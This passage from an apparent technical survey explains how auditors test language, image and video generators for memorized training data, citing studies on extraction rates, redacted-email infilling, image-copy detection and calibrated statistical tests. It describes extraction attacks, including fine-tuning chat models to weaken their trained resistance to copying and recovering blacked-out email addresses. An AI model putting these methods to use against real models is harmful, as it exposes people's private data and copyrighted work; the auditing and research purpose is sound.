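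Some researchers go further and match texts by meaning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and reports far higher memorization rates than exact matching would give. But a looser rule also produces more matches between texts that only share a subject, so an auditor who uses one has to apply it to the matched controls as well.

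### Searching for unknown texts

All these tests require a copy of the text, so a publisher can test its own novels and a developer can test its own training data. An auditor who wants to know what else the model might output has to search without a known text to look for, and then work out whether the output came from the training data.

An older attack of this kind tells the model to repeat one word forever. Sometimes the model breaks off and outputs training text instead. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, gave 500 such prompts to Llama 2 70B. It stopped repeating in 78% of cases, but much of what followed was meaningless. When memorized text did appear, it came after a sustained rise in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

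H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the vocabulary. H is 0 bits when one token is certain and 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely.

Ko and colleagues used this pattern to design an attack. They start from a short string of tokens and replace tokens to raise the average entropy along the string, which requires white-box access. They then prompt the model with the string and search for the output in an index of public training corpora. A match must be 50 consecutive tokens long, though a looser version allows a few mismatches. They discard highly repetitive matches. Up to 22.2% of prompts made Llama 2 70B output a verbatim match.

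Extracting memorized text from chat models is harder because their later training discourages copying. Ko and colleagues weakened that training by fine-tuning the models on questions paired with the wrong answers. Their attack then succeeded with up to 18.8% of prompts on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 and 10.6% on the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. An earlier fine-tuning attack, also without access to the training data, succeeded with 2.8% and 1.0%, respectively.

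These percentages are shares of prompts, so they can't be compared with the extraction rates above, which are shares of training texts. A model could output the same famous passage in response to a hundred prompts. One output that Ko and colleagues show begins "The Lord is my shepherd", the opening of a psalm that appears on many websites. A search without a target probably tends to find widely copied text like this, so it is a poor way to look for one patient's record. It is better suited to showing that a model can output training text at all, even a chat model whose ordinary replies contain none.

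### Training the model to reconstruct a text

Another approach starts from candidate texts and changes the model. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, suggest that weights hold traces of training data that the model's ordinary outputs don't reveal, and that further training can bring them out. Their method has four steps:

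1. Split each candidate text into a beginning and an ending.
2. Have the model write several endings for each beginning.
3. Reward endings that share words and phrases with the real one, and adjust the weights to make such endings more likely.
4. After many rounds, generate new endings and measure how close they come to the real ones.

Texts from the original training data should become easier to reconstruct than texts outside it. However, the model could learn the real endings during the audit. To limit this, Yin and colleagues compare each generated ending with a pool that contains the real ending and the endings of other candidates, and they reward the best match. The reward therefore doesn't directly indicate which ending belongs to which beginning.

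The method outputs a membership score, which is evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares the stronger version of the method with two alternatives that do not change the model's weights.

| Candidate texts | Model | Active reconstruction | Sampled endings, no training | Best test using token probabilities |
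|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book excerpts | Llama 2 7B | 78.4% | 73.6% | 63.3% |
| Wikipedia articles | Qwen2 7B | 60.6% | 54.3% | 50.6% |
| Scientific papers | Olmo 3 7B (chat version) | 92.4% | 81.5% | 71.1% |

Active reconstruction did best in all three cases, but the scores may be inflated. The unseen books and papers were newer than the training texts, so a method could partly succeed by detecting newer subjects. The Wikipedia test, which reduces this difference by pairing versions of articles, had the lowest score. The method also recovered little text. For the books, the best of 32 generated endings contained on average 5.7% of the real ending's phrases, compared with 4.9% without the extra training. The method is therefore useful for membership inference when an auditor has the weights and a list of suspect texts, but it adds little to extraction.

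### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Larger models memorize more. In Hayes and colleagues' test on Enron emails, the greedy extraction rate rose from 0.76% for Pythia 1B to 3.07% for Pythia 12B. Cooper and colleagues found a steeper rise for *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2. Allowing up to five edits, they could extract 240 passages from the 7-billion-parameter model, 535 from the 13-billion one and 4,324 from the 70-billion one. Exact matching would have missed 1,606 of the passages from the largest model, more than it would have missed in the smaller ones. Many of these near-verbatim copies differed from the original by as little as a space after a dash.

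Such comparisons can't separate size from repetition, because nobody outside the developer knows how often a famous book appeared in the training data. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) controlled both by training their own models on 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from public-domain books. They included 500 book passages at each of several repetition counts. The table shows the longest continuation each model reproduced exactly from a 50-token prefix, with the number of passages that reached that length in parentheses.

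| Times in the training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

After 128 repetitions, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short story, from each of almost half of its 500 passages. Each smaller model did this for either three passages or none.

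How strongly a model memorizes a text depends on how often the text is repeated relative to the size of the training data, and on when it appears in training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Texts repeated the same number of times were memorized less strongly when the whole corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread throughout. For Wikipedia passages, token probabilities were a more sensitive measure of memorization than exact reproduction. They showed a difference at four repetitions, while exact reproduction showed none until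 16.

Xu and colleagues found that the effect of prompt length on recall depends on where the prompt begins, whereas earlier studies had found that longer prompts helped. During training, a model reads text in windows of fixed length, here 8,192 tokens. When the prompt began at the start of a window, 50 tokens worked best, and longer prompts made the two smaller models recall less. When it began 64 or 128 tokens further in, recall fell sharply, and longer prompts recovered only part of the loss. The models apparently use the opening of the window as a cue for the rest.

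Unlike the developer, an outside auditor usually can't look up where the training windows began, and should therefore try prompts of several lengths from many starting points in the text. The content of the prompt also matters. In the largest model that Wei and colleagues trained on the smaller corpus, attacks that supplied most of a biography inferred the missing detail almost every time after 16 repetitions, but attacks that supplied only the name did much worse.

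### Diffusion language models and mixtures of experts

Most language models generate text from left to right, so the standard test prompts them with a prefix. A diffusion language model starts with blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps, in any order and often several at once. An auditor can therefore leave any part of a text visible and have the model fill in the rest.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the n-tries formula to diffusion language models in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. The generation probability is still a product of token probabilities, but it depends on the order in which the model fills the blanks, so they average it over many random orders. They also proved that, for a fixed order, filling the blanks in smaller groups makes an exact copy at least as likely as filling them in larger groups, provided that more correct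 context never makes the correct tokens less likely. An audit that fills many blanks at once to save time can therefore miss memorized text.

The direct comparison used a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size, both trained on the same data and then fine-tuned on Enron emails. LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, was also fine-tuned on them. The table shows how many of the 3,000 items of each type had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 tries when the prompt was the preceding 100 tokens.

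| Model | Filling method | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, 1.1 billion parameters | One token at a time | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | All at once | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | One token at a time | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B | All at once | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B | One token at a time | 179 | 23 |

The diffusion model of matching size leaked far less. But a diffusion model could also have used the text after the address, which this test hides. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on a mixture of texts and showed it 50 tokens of each 100-token excerpt. It reproduced the other 50 exactly in 0.18% of cases when shown the first 50, and in 0.41% when shown the first 25 and the last 25.

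The difference was larger for redacted documents. Suppose a court orders a company to release its emails with the addresses blacked out, and someone asks a model trained on the originals to fill them in. LLaDA-8B, fine-tuned on Enron emails, recovered 40.5% of the addresses when given the text around each gap, compared with 16.3% when given only the preceding text. Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model with the same fine-tuning, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text.

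But a left-to-right model can use the later text indirectly. Wang and Asokan had each model write 16 candidate addresses, inserted each candidate into the email, and kept the one that made the full text most probable. This raised Llama 2's rate to about 50%, so the left-to-right model still leaked more when the attacker used all the context.

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA-8B filled in only 1.4% of the email addresses, and Wang and Asokan take the increase after fine-tuning as proof that the model recovered real training data. Part of the increase could come from the model learning how Enron formed addresses from employees' names. Testing it on unseen Enron emails would have shown whether this happened. Phone numbers are harder to guess from a name, and the rate for those rose from 0.3% to 28.9%, so memorization probably explains much of the increase.

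The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is less direct because it comes from measuring overfitting rather than extraction. These models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, so they use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), small models of this type clearly got worse once their training data repeated four times, compared with eight times for ordinary models. The pattern depended on the total number of parameters, not the number used for each token. This suggests that an auditor should judge the risk of memorization in such a model by its total size.

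### Release tests and auditing tools

Some laboratories publish extraction tests when they release a model. For its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google sampled training texts across its corpora and ran the standard test with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had similar memorization rates, and the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower one. Approximate matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. Google also ran an automatic detector for personal information on the memorized outputs and found none. This result is reassuring about the typical training text, but a random sample is unlikely to include any particular record, and the detector examined only texts that the test had extracted.

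*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes a more demanding test. The developers prompted the model with prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens from book passages it had seen up to 128 times, then compared its 500-token continuations with the originals. They measured overlap with Rouge-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average score was about 0.18 at every repetition count and prefix length, the same as for unrelated books. The developers credit Goldfish loss, a training method that skips some tokens when it adjusts the weights, so that the model never learns a passage as a continuous sequence. An average over long continuations could still hide a few short passages that the model is fairly likely to generate, which a probabilistic test would find.

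*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from Meta that automates much of this work. It runs membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks. For language models, it takes a list of prompts and target texts, generates outputs under a chosen sampling rule, and records token-level scores. A separate part of the tool turns these results into extraction rates and other measures of leakage, so an auditor can change a threshold without repeating the attack. The tool can also estimate a lower bound on epsilon, the parameter of differential privacy, from how much more often a membership test flags training items than unseen ones. If the test flags 1% of training items and 0.1% of unseen items, the estimate is ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001), or about 2.3. The auditor still has to choose the prompts, target texts and unseen items, and a poor choice of any of them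 will make the report misleading.

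## Extracting training images from an image generator

Unlike a language model, which can repeat a passage verbatim, an image generator rarely reproduces a photograph pixel for pixel. An auditor therefore has to decide how close an output must come to a training image to count as a copy, and this choice can change the result of the audit.

### From noise to picture

Most of the evidence concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, an algorithm mixes a training image x with random noise ε to make a noisy version

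x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a varies from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The model sees x′ and predicts the noise, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. A text-to-image model also receives the image's caption, so it learns which pictures go with which words.

To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, while the user's prompt guides every step. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed, so different seeds normally produce different pictures for the same prompt. If the model has memorized an image that goes with the prompt, many seeds produce almost the same picture.

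### Finding copies by repeating a caption

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, built an extraction test on this pattern:

1. Find training images that have many near-duplicates in the training data, and take their captions.
2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption, with different seeds.
3. Look for a group of at least ten pictures in which every pair nearly coincides.
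4. Compare the pictures in each group with the training images.

The third step does not use the training images, so it can cheaply narrow down a huge number of outputs. The measure of closeness is the root-mean-square difference between pixels,

d(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n)

where n is the number of pixel values. It is 0 for identical pictures and at most 1. Two unrelated pictures with the same gray background can score as close, so for the third step Nasr and colleagues cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of tiles.

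The researchers ran the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model with 890 million parameters, trained on 160 million images. They generated 175 million pictures from the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. These included copies of 94 training images, each within a distance of 0.15 of the original. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The researchers also checked by eye the 1,000 outputs most likely to be copies, which brought the total to 109. More than half of the extracted images were photographs of a recognizable person.

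Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The search had started from duplicated images, so this alone doesn't show that images appearing only once are safe from extraction. Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered none. From Imagen, a non-public Google model with 2 billion parameters, they recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once in the data, and 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. They attribute Imagen's higher rates to its size and to longer training on a smaller dataset.

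In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 small images, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model reproduced 986 training images, compared with 1,280 for the original. Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorization, but much can remain.

### Measuring similarity

A fixed cutoff for pixel distance works poorly for simple pictures. When Nasr and colleagues searched a million outputs of their CIFAR-10 models for matches closer than 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. They switched to a relative distance, which divides the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. If a picture of a sky is 0.06 from its nearest training image and 0.07 from the 50 nearest on average, its relative distance is 0.06 ÷ 0.035, or about 1.7. A picture of a car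 at 0.07 from its nearest image and 0.20 from the 50 nearest on average has a relative distance of 0.07 ÷ 0.10, or 0.7. The car picture is more likely to be a copy, although its pixel distance is larger.

Pixel distance also misses copies that the model has shifted, cropped or partly repainted. *SolidMark* (2025) distinguishes pixel-level memorization from reconstructive memorization, in which a specific object or person from a training image reappears in an otherwise different picture. Most researchers detect reconstructive memorization with SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a network that turns each picture into an embedding. The similarity between two embeddings is close to 1 for a copy and close to 0 for unrelated pictures.

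The two measures can give very different counts. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) examined 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already known to reproduce. Of 1,826 pictures generated from prompts that trigger these images, only 39 were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced five of the 61. Most of the other pictures that resembled their source had copied its layout.

Researchers have not agreed on an SSCD threshold. Studies have used 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75, so their counts are not comparable. Majhi and Bagchi tested the rule that an image is memorized if any output for it exceeds 0.5. The rule flagged 39 of the 61 images. For matched controls, which were training images of the same kind that the model had not memorized, only one of 2,365 outputs exceeded 0.5. They then used the controls to set a threshold for the median similarity of each image's outputs, allowing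 an expected 5% of the flagged images to be false alarms. This method flagged 36 images.

The totals are close, but the two methods agreed on only 30 images. The median finds images that the model usually copies, while the highest score also finds images that it copies occasionally. When Majhi and Bagchi applied the highest score to images and controls with 12 outputs each, they flagged about 46 images. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can ever output a particular photograph should use the highest score and generate the same number of outputs for each control as for each image, because more outputs produce higher maximums.

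### Templates, fragments and resemblance

Online shops often paste many designs onto one stock photograph, so the training data can contain thousands of pictures that are identical except for the print on a T-shirt. A model can memorize the shared part, called a template, without memorizing any complete picture.

In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) looked for memorized templates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using its training data. They collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirts", from shop websites and combined each with words like "floral" or "blue". They generated 11,400 pictures, masked the area of each where the design goes, and compared what remained, by software and by eye, to find near-duplicates. They identified 67 templates. One ordinary prompt, "blue Unisex T-Shirt", produced the face of a real person.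 They traced the sources of many pictures by reverse image search.

A template is easier to extract than a particular photograph, and Yarkoni and colleagues chose phrases from the kind of website where templates are common. This may partly explain why their approach looks far more efficient than recovering 109 images from 175 million outputs.

An audit that compares each output only with the image paired with its caption can miss memorized templates completely. Majhi and Bagchi matched prompts that trigger memorization in Stable Diffusion 2 to 164 source images, and none of the 164 passed their test. But 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some image in the set, usually one that shared a template with the expected image. When Majhi and Bagchi counted a match to any image in the set, 189 of the 197 prompts passed.

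Copied fragments cause a similar problem. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) compared a whole-picture resemblance score with a measure of how much visual material an output reuses. Among outputs with the highest resemblance score, the reuse measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. *MMDT* (2025) found that six open models tend to reproduce the "Getty Images" watermark. The watermark is good evidence that the training data included Getty's pictures, but it does not show which ones.

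Resemblance to a person or character is even weaker evidence. Stable Diffusion draws a recognizable Barack Obama, but the example that Nasr and colleagues checked was more than 0.3 from every training image, so they did not count it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that CommonCanvas-XL-C draws recognizable versions of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse, although its training images were all Creative Commons photographs and included no copyrighted imagery of the characters. The model may have learned their appearance from photographs of costumes or toys, so such a picture does not show that it memorized a film still or a comic panel.

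### Diffusion models and GANs

Nasr and colleagues also compared diffusion models with GANs, an older type of generator. They generated about a million pictures from each of seven finished models trained on CIFAR-10 and counted the distinct training images that appeared. A lower FID is better.

| Model | Type | Training images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
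| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

At the same quality, the best diffusion model reproduced twice as many training images as the best GAN. This may be because diffusion models are trained to restore the training images themselves. A GAN's generator never receives those images and learns only from the feedback of a second network, which is trained to tell real pictures from generated ones.

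GANs and diffusion models tend to memorize the same pictures. In one comparison, a GAN reproduced 361 training images and a set of diffusion models reproduced 1,280, with 244 in common. The overlap would have been about ten by chance, so some pictures are apparently easier to memorize whatever the method.

Majhi and Bagchi found a similar difference with smaller training sets. Of 500 outputs from a diffusion model trained on 100 pictures, 483 were copies. The number fell to 103 for a model trained on 500 pictures and to zero for models trained on 2,000 or more. None of 13 GANs and autoencoders (another older type) produced a copy, even with training sets as small as 50 pictures. The zeros for larger training sets don't rule out copying. Nasr and colleagues' models, each trained on 25,000 pictures, yielded about one new training image per 800 outputs, and a test with 500 outputs could easily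 miss copying at that rate.

### Newer image and video generators

Much of the research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested the newer Stable Diffusion 3.0 with 500 prompts known to trigger memorization in older models, and only 39 produced a similarity above 0.3. The newer model may have memorized less, or it may have memorized other images, and finding those would require a new search of its training data.

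Some newer generators work more like language models, turning a picture into a sequence of tokens and predicting each part from the parts before it. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, tested several that were trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labeled photographs. They had each model predict all the tokens of every training image in a single pass, and kept the 5,000 images with the smallest errors. They then gave the model the first part of each of these images and let it generate the rest. With a similarity threshold of 0.75, they extracted 698 images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. The same procedure produced no matches for images outside the training data.

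Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that autoregressive image generators leak much more than diffusion models. The extraction counts are weak support for this, because the opening of an image reveals far more about it than a caption does. Their membership test that treats both types of model identically is a better comparison. It identified training images of the autoregressive models better than chance, but not those of the diffusion models.

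Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied video generators in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, using 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public collection. They counted an output as copying content if any of its frames had an SSCD similarity above 0.4 with any frame of the training clip. To detect copied motion, they compared how each pixel moves from frame to frame, ignoring still shots and simple camera pans.

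| Generator | Training data checked | Outputs that copied content | Outputs that copied motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid clips | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| ModelScope | Still images | 15.40% | not applicable |
| LaVie | WebVid clips | 20.21% | 25.25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid clips | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid clips | 3.93% | 22.68% |
| RaMViD (takes no captions) | UCF-101 clips | 45.00% | 23.75% |

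The still images come from the training data of Stable Diffusion, the image model on which ModelScope is built, so an audit of a video generator also has to cover the image model inside it. The copying rates are for prompts chosen to trigger copying, and ordinary prompts would probably produce lower rates.

In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the milder conclusion that the seven video generators they tested do not reproduce training data at the pixel level. They tested the generators, including the closed models Luma, Pika and Nova Reel, on 1,000 WebVid captions, and average similarity to the training clips was between 0.22 and 0.25. But a low average does not rule out a few copies. Both studies tested VideoCrafter2, and Chen and colleagues found that almost 4% of its outputs passed their threshold even though its average was only 0.27. Potter and colleagues also saw watermarks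 from the training data in some of its videos.

*Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) points out that when a generator animates a still picture, a protected character in the video may come from the picture the user supplied. An auditor should therefore keep every input along with the output.

### Access to the model, the captions and the training data

The repeated-caption test needs only black-box access, but it takes hundreds of outputs per caption, and a hosted service may refuse some prompts. *MMDT* found that the DALL-E models sometimes refused to draw celebrities.

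An auditor with the weights can screen captions faster by comparing the noise the model predicts when given a caption with the noise it predicts without one. A memorized caption shifts the prediction strongly towards one picture, so the difference is unusually large. Chen and colleagues adapted this method to video. Using a single denoising step, it identified copied content with an AUROC of 89% and took 0.7 seconds. Averaging over all 50 steps raised the AUROC to 98% but took 35 seconds.

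Both methods need candidate captions to use as prompts. Yarkoni and colleagues could guess captions because shop listings follow a pattern, but a private photograph may have a caption that nobody would guess. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that generators without caption input are harder to search because no prompt can steer them towards a memorized picture.

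An auditor also needs the original image to confirm a copy. Near-identical outputs suggest memorization, but a model may draw a simple subject the same way every time. Without the captions or the training set, an auditor cannot confirm most copies. Reverse image search can find the original only if it is on the public web. If a generator trained on hospital scans kept producing the same scan, only someone with access to the hospital's files could check whether it belonged to a real patient.

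## Deciding whether a match proves memorization

An output that matches a training text word for word doesn't prove that the model memorized the text. The model may have produced it because the text is short, easy to predict, or already in the prompt.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model can match text without having memorized it. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it predicted the next token. It was right for 65% of passages from its training data and 58% of passages outside it, so a one-token match is almost no evidence of memorization.

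The "repeat after me" test described earlier is an extreme case of a prompt that contains the answer. The chat version of the model repeated 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of newer ones. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for an extraction rate, which would be inflated, as the attack accuracy for reconstructed faces was.

A published method can also give a false positive. One attack searches for a string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, with a 14-token string for a 17-token sentence. But it also succeeded on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, with a 22-token string for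 a 23-token sentence. That string included several words from the remark. So this method can't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

### The matched comparison

The remedy is to run exactly the same procedure on matched controls. Cooper and colleagues turn this into a conformal test, a standard statistical method that ranks a new item among known ones. The auditor computes a score, such as the generation probability, for the suspect passage and for N controls. The p-value is

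p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose two of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the suspect passage. If the model had never seen the passage, and the passage were otherwise like the controls, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 5,001 scores. The chance of it falling in the top three would be p = 3/5,001, or about 0.06%.

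The auditor chooses a false-positive rate before looking at the scores. At a rate of 0.1%, a passage counts as memorized only if it scores above the fifth-highest of the 5,000 controls, so the passage in the example qualifies. The smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, so a test stricter than that needs more controls. A "repeat after me" prompt doesn't help a passage pass this test, because it raises the scores of the controls as much as those of the training passages.

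The guarantee requires that the training data not contain the controls, even in slightly altered form. The auditor must also select the controls in the same way as the suspect passages, from the same kind of source and at the same length, and score them with the same prompts and settings. If the controls are harder to predict than the suspect passages, the threshold will be too low and the auditor will raise false alarms more often than the stated rate. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold may be too high, causing the auditor to miss memorized text.

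The stated rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn, so the true rate for one particular set could be higher. With 5,000 independently drawn controls and a target of 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that the true rate for that set is no more than 0.18%.

Finally, the guarantee covers one passage at a time. An auditor who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should expect about five false alarms. The simplest correction sets the rate for each passage by dividing the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of passages. With 5,000 controls, an auditor can test only 250 passages this way while keeping that chance at 5%. Less demanding corrections limit the expected share of false alarms among the passages flagged as memorized.

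### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to 5,000 passages from OLMo 2's training data, taken from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50.

| Measure | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
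|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability needed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor is the rate at which the greedy test would flag unseen passages, estimated from the controls. It is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate for 10-token endings and close to zero for 50-token endings. Comparing the floor with the extraction rate doesn't show which reproduced passages the model predicted without having memorized them.

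The last row shows more memorization for the long endings than for the short ones, although the short endings seem to reveal ten times as much in the first row. Many unseen 10-token endings are so predictable that a training passage stands out only if the model is almost certain of it. The model hardly ever gives an unseen 50-token ending a noticeable probability, so a training passage of that length can stand out with a probability of about 1 in 110,000.

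The comparison also helps test whether larger models memorize more. Larger models are better at predicting any text, so a higher reproduction rate could reflect better prediction instead of memorization. Cooper and colleagues repeated the 50-token test on three sizes of OLMo 2, setting a separate threshold for each. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the share of passages memorized, after subtracting that rate, rose from 15.78% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 19.82% for the 13-billion one and 23.22% for the 32-billion one. Larger models therefore seem to memorize more. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the smallest model still memorized clearly less than the other two, which were level at about 3.7%.

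### Testing a single book

A publisher usually wants to know about one particular book, and the p-value does not suit that question. Passages from the same book overlap and resemble each other, so they can't serve as thousands of separate controls. Cooper and colleagues instead use what they call a census:

1. Score every 50-token passage in the book, using the 50 tokens before it as the prompt.
2. Do the same for a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended.
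3. Remove passages from the newer book that quote older texts.
4. Take the highest remaining score in the newer book, round it up to the next power of ten, and use it as the threshold.
5. Calculate coverage, the share of the first book that lies in passages scoring above the threshold.

They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that was part of its training data. The last column shows the coverage when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

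| Book | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | not reported |

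Even a threshold as low as 10⁻²¹ requires the model to give each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.38 on average. No passage of *The Secret of Secrets* in Dan Brown's own words exceeded this threshold, while passages covering more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did. *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, yet only one of its passages exceeded the threshold. A book can therefore be in the training data without the model memorizing a detectable amount of it.

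A census has no certified false-positive rate. The threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book, and a different book by the same author could have given a higher or lower threshold. The last column shows that most of the coverage remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher, which makes this uncertainty less of a concern. However, that increase is small when spread over 50 tokens. For *The Da Vinci Code*, it raises the required average probability per token from 0.38 to 0.48.

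### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A passage with a generation probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it scores above the threshold set by the controls and a fixed procedure can produce it with near certainty within a realistic number of queries.

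With a limit of 100,000 queries per passage, a passage needs a generation probability of at least about 0.00003 to count as extractable. Passages that meet this standard cover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, while all memorized passages cover 68.5%. Allowing up to five edits raises the extractable share to 18.7%. The beam search described earlier can also recover some passages that random sampling would almost never produce.

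An audit report should give both figures, because the larger one estimates how much of the book the weights encode, while the smaller one estimates how much someone could extract by prompting the model with the 50 tokens before each passage.

### Near-copies in the training data

Some researchers doubt that extraction is reliable evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues cite two 2025 papers for this view: *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*, by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, and *How much do language models memorize?*, by John Morris and colleagues. Both argue that models can reproduce texts word for word even when those exact texts were not in the training data. If so, a verbatim match would not prove that a model had seen the text.

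Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates from the texts it treated as unseen. Suppose a developer deletes a news article from the training data but leaves in a copy from another website that differs by a comma. A model that then completes the article has still learned it from the training data. They add that even if models can complete some unseen texts, the matched comparison accounts for this, because those completions raise the controls' scores and therefore the threshold.

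Near-copies easily slip into control sets, as happened in these experiments. Of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls from 2024, 12 contained older text. The model had reproduced the 50-token ending of only one control by greedy decoding, and that control was among the 12, so the true floor was even lower than 0.04%. At the strictest setting, where a passage must beat every control, removing the 12 raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Among the books, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen many times.

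The reply convincingly defends calibrated tests, but it doesn't show that near-copies explain every completion in the two papers. It also leaves a risk of bias, because removing high-scoring controls can only lower the threshold, so an auditor who keeps looking for reasons to remove them will find more memorization. Cooper and colleagues removed a book passage only after finding an earlier source for it, and a person checked each one. An auditor should adopt a similar rule before seeing the scores and list any controls removed.

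A valid match shows that the training data contained the text or a near-copy of it, but not which copy. A newspaper could use such a match to show that a model memorized its article, but not that the developer took the article from the newspaper's website.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

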